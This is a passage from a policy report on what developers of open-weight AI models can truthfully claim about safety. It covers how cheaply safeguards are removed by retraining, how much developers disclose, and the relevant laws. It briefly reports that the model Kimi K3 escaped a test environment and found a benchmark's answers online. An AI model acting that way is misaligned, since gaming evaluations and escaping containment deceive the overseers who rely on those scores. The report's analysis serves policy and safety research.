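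| Deceptive recordings | Varies | Little | Occasionally very large | Small for a planned hoax |
| Cyberattacks | Fewer | Considerable, but falling | From trivial to very large | Large for beginners, small for professionals |

Friction should be most effective against sexual deepfakes made by classmates, former partners and acquaintances. There are many such offenders, they mostly rely on what others have made, and some act out of curiosity or to amuse their friends. Some may stop if they learn what the law says, since a fifth of the teenagers in Thorn's survey thought it was legal to make deepfake nudes of someone else. Offenders who trade models on dark-web forums have shown that they will put in effort and learn from one another, so extra effort should deter fewer of them.

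Fraudsters can remove a safeguard once and then use the model on every victim they contact, so the removal adds very little effort per crime. An obstacle that recurred with each message, such as a hosted service that keeps closing their accounts, would bother them more, but a downloaded model poses no such obstacle.

Cyberattacks are the hardest to classify because the skill they require is changing. The novices in the biology trial had to do the work by hand, whereas a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, as Kimi K3 did in the two governments' test. As models get better at this, a beginner with an unprotected model will come closer to the capable group in the example above, and it will matter more when somebody shares a model with its safeguards removed.

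## What developers can truthfully claim

Safeguards that make misuse take more effort may deter a curious teenager more than a professional hacker, but a developer can claim this benefit for its own model only if it knows what that model's safeguards do. Most developers of open-weight models publish too little for outsiders to judge such claims.

### What developers disclose

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular families of open-weight video models and searched the technical reports and licences for measures against non-consensual intimate imagery. They also wrote to the developers of all ten and got one brief reply. The makers of CogVideoX said they had filtered the training data and tested the model for sexual content, but did not explain how.

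| Measure | Model families whose developers mentioned it, of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material out of the training data | 2 (one only by email) |
| Training the model to lose the ability or to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | 2 (one only by email) |
| Testing it again after modification | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Forbidding such imagery in the licence | 5 |

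Developers mentioned licence terms most often, although these do the least to stop people who intend harm. Nvidia gave the fullest account of testing. Its report on its Cosmos models describes tests for sexual content and child sexual abuse material.

Casper and colleagues surveyed the ten most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, taking one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section, but some of them were describing later safety training, not the removal of harmful material from the original data. None of the ten mentioned staged release, training against tampering or ways to trace derivatives. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after modification. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported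 such tests before release.

Developers may have taken precautions without writing about them, so Casper and colleagues warn against using their survey as a scorecard. Kamachee and colleagues may have missed some precautions because they read only English documents and several of the developers are Chinese. Practices have also changed since 2025. Thinking Machines has tested modified versions of its Inkling models, and Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

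A published safety policy doesn't fill the gap by itself. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

### Who is responsible for later misuse

How much a developer ought to disclose depends partly on how much of the later harm it is responsible for. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video generator without effective filtering, adds too few safeguards afterwards and then publishes the weights. Their best argument is that by 2025 any developer of video models could see what people had done with Stable Diffusion, and researchers had described measures that would make the same abuse harder. Also, because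 few developers train such models and many people modify them, a precaution taken by the developer affects more models than one taken later.

A developer could reply that it foresaw the harm but could not have reduced it by much. The history of Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't show how much abuse its filter prevented. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not link particular safeguards to later harm, because developers disclose so little. They also accept that consenting adults and abusers want nearly the same abilities from a model, so a strict filter also restricts lawful users. These are good reasons to argue about how strict a safeguard should be, but they hardly excuse a developer that adopted none.

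Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, would divide the responsibility among more people, which has the advantage of asking them to do only what they can. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for building websites, and compares it to AI models. Someone who runs a fraudulent site on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles newly discovered security flaws. By the same reasoning, a model's developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and a hosting platform for the checks it makes on files. Companies that build products are responsible for what those products can do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse.

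It works less well when one person fills several of these roles. Somebody who makes deepfakes at home with a downloaded model both sets up the system and misuses it. The only others who had any control are the developer and whoever hosted the files, so under Buytaert's own principle, what the developer did before release matters a good deal. Buytaert's comparison with bars also fits badly. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone, but unlike a bartender, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see its users. Buytaert's other comparison, with carmakers that certify their vehicles against safety standards, is closer.

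Others argue that model safeguards get too much attention. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, lists others who can prevent harm: banks can block payments, social networks can remove content and security firms can repair flaws. These defences work whichever model an offender used, even one that nobody can withdraw. This makes the argument persuasive for fraud, which filtering a model's training data can do little to prevent. Saxe (2026) makes a similar case about hacking in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to check it before they release it.

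This argument is weakest for sexual deepfakes. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but if classmates have already seen a fake image, taking it down only limits further harm. Defenders of software also need time. October 2026 brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that people called it "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, and a rush of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws first. But the AI Frontiers essay relied partly on the claim, made in August 2025, that the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages", which is much harder to defend now.

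Others conclude that developers should not publish some models at all. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access. Anyone could download small models made for teaching, while only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, through a supervised service. Public bodies would assign each model to a tier, taking into account whether its safeguards survive hostile retraining. The argument for restricting access this way is that losing control over a model does more harm the more capable the model is.

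The proposal does less about sexual deepfakes, because people can make them with image generators far less capable than the most advanced AI systems. The AI Frontiers essay warns that withholding models would make businesses and public agencies depend on a few large companies. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger, not just send people to another country's models. Buytaert does not count fraud or abuse as catastrophic, so this test would leave most of the harms in this report to other rules.

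Özcan and colleagues would allow open weights only after a developer has demonstrated that a model is safe enough. No developer could meet that condition if it were taken literally, because no test can rule out every danger. A workable version would require specific results against a specific kind of attacker.

These writers disagree much less about what a developer owes the public before releasing a model than about who should be held responsible for misuse or whether governments should ever block a release. Buytaert holds developers responsible for testing, and the AI Frontiers essay would accept requiring outside evaluation and a documented release decision if necessary. Misleading people about those tests would be hard to defend on any of these views.

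### What the law requires

Kamachee and colleagues quote an Arkansas law that comes close to their own position. Act 827, enacted in April 2025, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of image-generation technology used to create a deepfake if the developer "did not have reasonable safeguards in place". The clause does not define "reasonable", so for an open-weight model much would depend on whether a court accepted a safeguard that users can remove. A filter that anyone can switch off would be hard to defend. A developer would have better evidence if it had filtered its training data and measured how well the effect survived retraining, even if the results were discouraging.

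The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

Few people who remove safeguards will approach that threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so a modifier would need about 700,000, costing $3.5 million at $5 an hour. The attacks on safeguards described earlier took hours. Someone who strips a model's safeguards will therefore almost never become its provider under the guidelines. The original developer is the provider of the model it released but not of the altered copy, which leaves a gap in the AI Act's rules for models. Other laws may apply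 to people who use the copy to commit fraud or make sexual deepfakes.

The original developer's duties mostly concern the period before release. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor once released. The code encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on their models.

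California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

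SB 53 covers few of the claims in this report. By its definition, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That excludes sexual deepfakes and almost all fraud. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia H100 processors, which in a common number format perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at that speed, the total would be less than a tenth of the threshold:

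2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI's statements about the risks of gpt-oss therefore appear to fall outside the ban.

General consumer law, such as the US Federal Trade Commission Act, covers more. The Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Commission treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it. In 2025 the Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general text. A developer would take a similar risk if it told customers that nobody could retrain its image model to produce sexual images but had never tried to do so itself.

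Regulators find vague praise much harder to challenge than a test score, which anyone with the weights and the test could check. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI writes that "Safety is foundational to our approach to open models", which would be very difficult to prove false. A cautious company therefore has some legal reason to stay vague.

### A scale of claims

Readers can do more with a claim if they know what would show it to be false. Claims about the safety of an open-weight model can be arranged by how much they depend on other people's behaviour:

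| Claim | Invented example | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did this" | "We removed sexual images from the training data" | How much the developer removed, how much the filter missed, and an outside check | Whether it worked |
| "As released, it scored this" | "The model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests" | The exact version, the test, the number of attempts and the margin of error | What the model does after modification |
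| "After modification at this cost, it scored this" | "After $500 of further training, it refused 40" | The attacker's skill, data, time and money, and attempts by independent testers | Whether a better attacker would get further |
| "Nobody will use it for this" | "Nobody will use the model for fraud" | Control over every copy | Nothing, but the developer cannot have this evidence |

A statement about what the developer did is a conduct claim. The two kinds of score concern capability, and the claim in the table's last row is an outcome promise.

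Claims about its own conduct are the easiest for a developer to make truthfully, but outsiders can seldom check them. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could one day let a developer prove that it had left out a certain kind of training data without revealing the rest. For the largest models, these methods still take far too much computing power. Until that changes, a developer could let an auditor inspect a sample of the data.

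Scores are easier to check, and open weights help because anyone can rerun the test on the same model. But scores need context. NIST, the US standards agency, attached a wider margin of error to its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability than to its estimates for other models, because it had results from only one set of 41 tasks. A model can also cheat. According to Constantin, K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Cheating makes a score overstate a model's ability and refusals make it understate that ability, so a developer should report whether it checked for both.

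The public can learn most about an open-weight model from tests done after it has been modified, but the results are easy to overstate. Suppose a developer spends $500 trying to undo a safeguard and fails. It can truthfully report that this attack failed, but not that any successful attack would cost more than $500, because that would be a claim about every method anyone might try. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to measure an attack's effort, and may count training steps, text, computing power or work. They also warn that, without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that do well only in the test they chose. Independent testers who choose their own methods would make it harder for developers to rely on such safeguards.

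A developer can also make a prediction without making a promise. "We expect this filter to reduce misuse" is honest if the developer believes it and explains why. To support the prediction later, the developer would need to compare misuse of the filtered model with misuse of similar models that lacked the filter, and consider whether people switched to another model. The record of Stable Diffusion 2 shows how difficult that comparison is, so for most developers the prediction will remain an informed guess.

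### An overclaim rewritten

Suppose that a company announces a new open-weight image generator as follows:

> Our model is safe by design. We removed harmful content from its training data, and nobody can use it to make sexual images of real people.

"Safe by design" has no agreed test. "Removed harmful content" implies that the company removed all of it, which no known filter does for billions of images. The claim that nobody can make sexual images may be nearly true on the day of release, but it will be false as soon as somebody retrains the model. With invented figures, an honest version might read:

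> We ran an automatic filter over 2 billion training images and removed the 110 million that it rated as sexual. Our staff then checked 10,000 of the remaining images and found 12 that the filter had missed, so about 2.3 million sexual images probably remain. As released, the model produced a sexual image in 3 of 1,000 attempts. After we trained it further on sexual images, which cost about $10, it produced one in 610 of 1,000 attempts. An outside laboratory got a similar result with its own methods for $6. We did not use pictures of real people in these tests, but we assume that a retrained model could also produce sexual images of them. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it this way, and we cannot detect or reverse it. We expect the filter to deter some people who would not retrain the model themselves, but we don't know how many. It will not deter people who find a copy that someone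 else has retrained. Our licence forbids sexual images of real people without their consent. If you offer the model to the public, you will need your own filters on requests and images.

This version is much longer and less flattering, but readers can use it. A business learns that it has to add its own filters, and a hosting platform learns that it should expect abusive derivatives soon after release. Other researchers can try to beat the $6 attack, and they can use that figure for comparison if the company later claims that a new model is safer.

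The company could also state the main point in one sentence on its home page: "We filtered sexual images out of the training data, which makes abuse harder, but someone with the right skills can undo this for about $10."

Publishing the price probably does little to encourage abuse, because the statement gives no data or settings that would help anyone carry out the training, and people with the necessary skill probably already know that it is cheap. A developer that found an unusually easy attack would have more reason to keep the details private, and good reason to delay the release.

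### Moonshot's and OpenAI's wording

Moonshot supported its claims about Kimi K3.1 Pro unusually well by publishing hacking scores both with security material left in the training data and with it removed. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. Maier calls such comparisons rare and suggests asking other developers for them.

Moonshot's statement of principle promises less than it might seem to. The company said it would "aim not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, AsiaOne reported. "Aim" expresses only an intention, so Moonshot could fail without breaking its word. The "absolute frontier" also includes closed models. According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by pointing out that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, a company could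 release the most dangerous open-weight model so far if some closed, monitored model was better at hacking.

Moonshot's figures describe the model as released, whereas OpenAI also reported a test after modification. OpenAI wrote that "even with robust fine-tuning", gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The sentence names the version and the threshold, and its past tense is right because it reports a test result rather than predicting what every attacker will achieve. Its weakest part is the description of OpenAI's own training tools as "field-leading", which does not specify how much time, money or data the imagined attacker had. Readers have to find those details in the accompanying study.

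OpenAI was less careful about whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It wrote, "We found that the answer is no," and explained that on most of the tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the modified gpt-oss. That evidence supports a narrower statement, such as "not by much, on most of our tests, compared with the models available in August 2025".

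The abstract of the study by Wallace and colleagues also slightly oversimplifies the results. It states that the modified gpt-oss "underperforms OpenAI o3", but the two did about equally well on several of the biology tests. It would have been more accurate to say that the modified model did about as well as o3 or worse.

These are small faults in a document that is more candid than most. OpenAI stated plainly that it could not revoke access to the model, and an appendix to the card separately lists the outside experts' recommendations that OpenAI followed and those it did not.

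### What candour costs

Developers that disclose more also attract more criticism, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that secrecy tends to reinforce itself for this reason. In their own study, they could question Alibaba's filtering because Alibaba had mentioned it in a sentence, but they could say little about the safeguards of developers that had mentioned none. OpenAI likewise gave critics the evidence that its filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

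A frank statement could also be used against the company in court. If a company admits that its safeguard can be undone for $10, a prosecutor in Arkansas might quote the admission to show that the safeguard was not reasonable. The company could answer that it had tested the model and warned people, but its lawyers may still prefer to publish nothing.

Requiring every developer to publish the same basic facts would remove much of this disadvantage. The AI Frontiers essay, which opposes most restrictions on open-weight models, says there are few good objections to requiring outside evaluations and a documented release decision. Small developers would need some allowance, since outside tests cost money. Developers could also make it easier for others to check their claims. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers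 from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Modest claims, however, don't distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Every open-weight developer can truthfully say "We cannot control what people do with our model", even one that filtered nothing and tested nothing. If the public accepts that sentence as a full account, a careful developer gains little from its extra work. Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which a company makes its work look safer than it is, but a company can also use the limits of safeguards as an excuse for not trying any.

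To guard against this, a developer could list the main precautions available for its kind of model and explain which it used, which it rejected and why. It might have rejected a stricter filter because it made the model too bad at drawing people, or staged release because it could not afford to run a hosted service. Readers could then judge whether those reasons were good enough. If the developer's own tests showed that abuse would be cheap, readers should also ask why it released the model, because admitting a danger does not justify the release.
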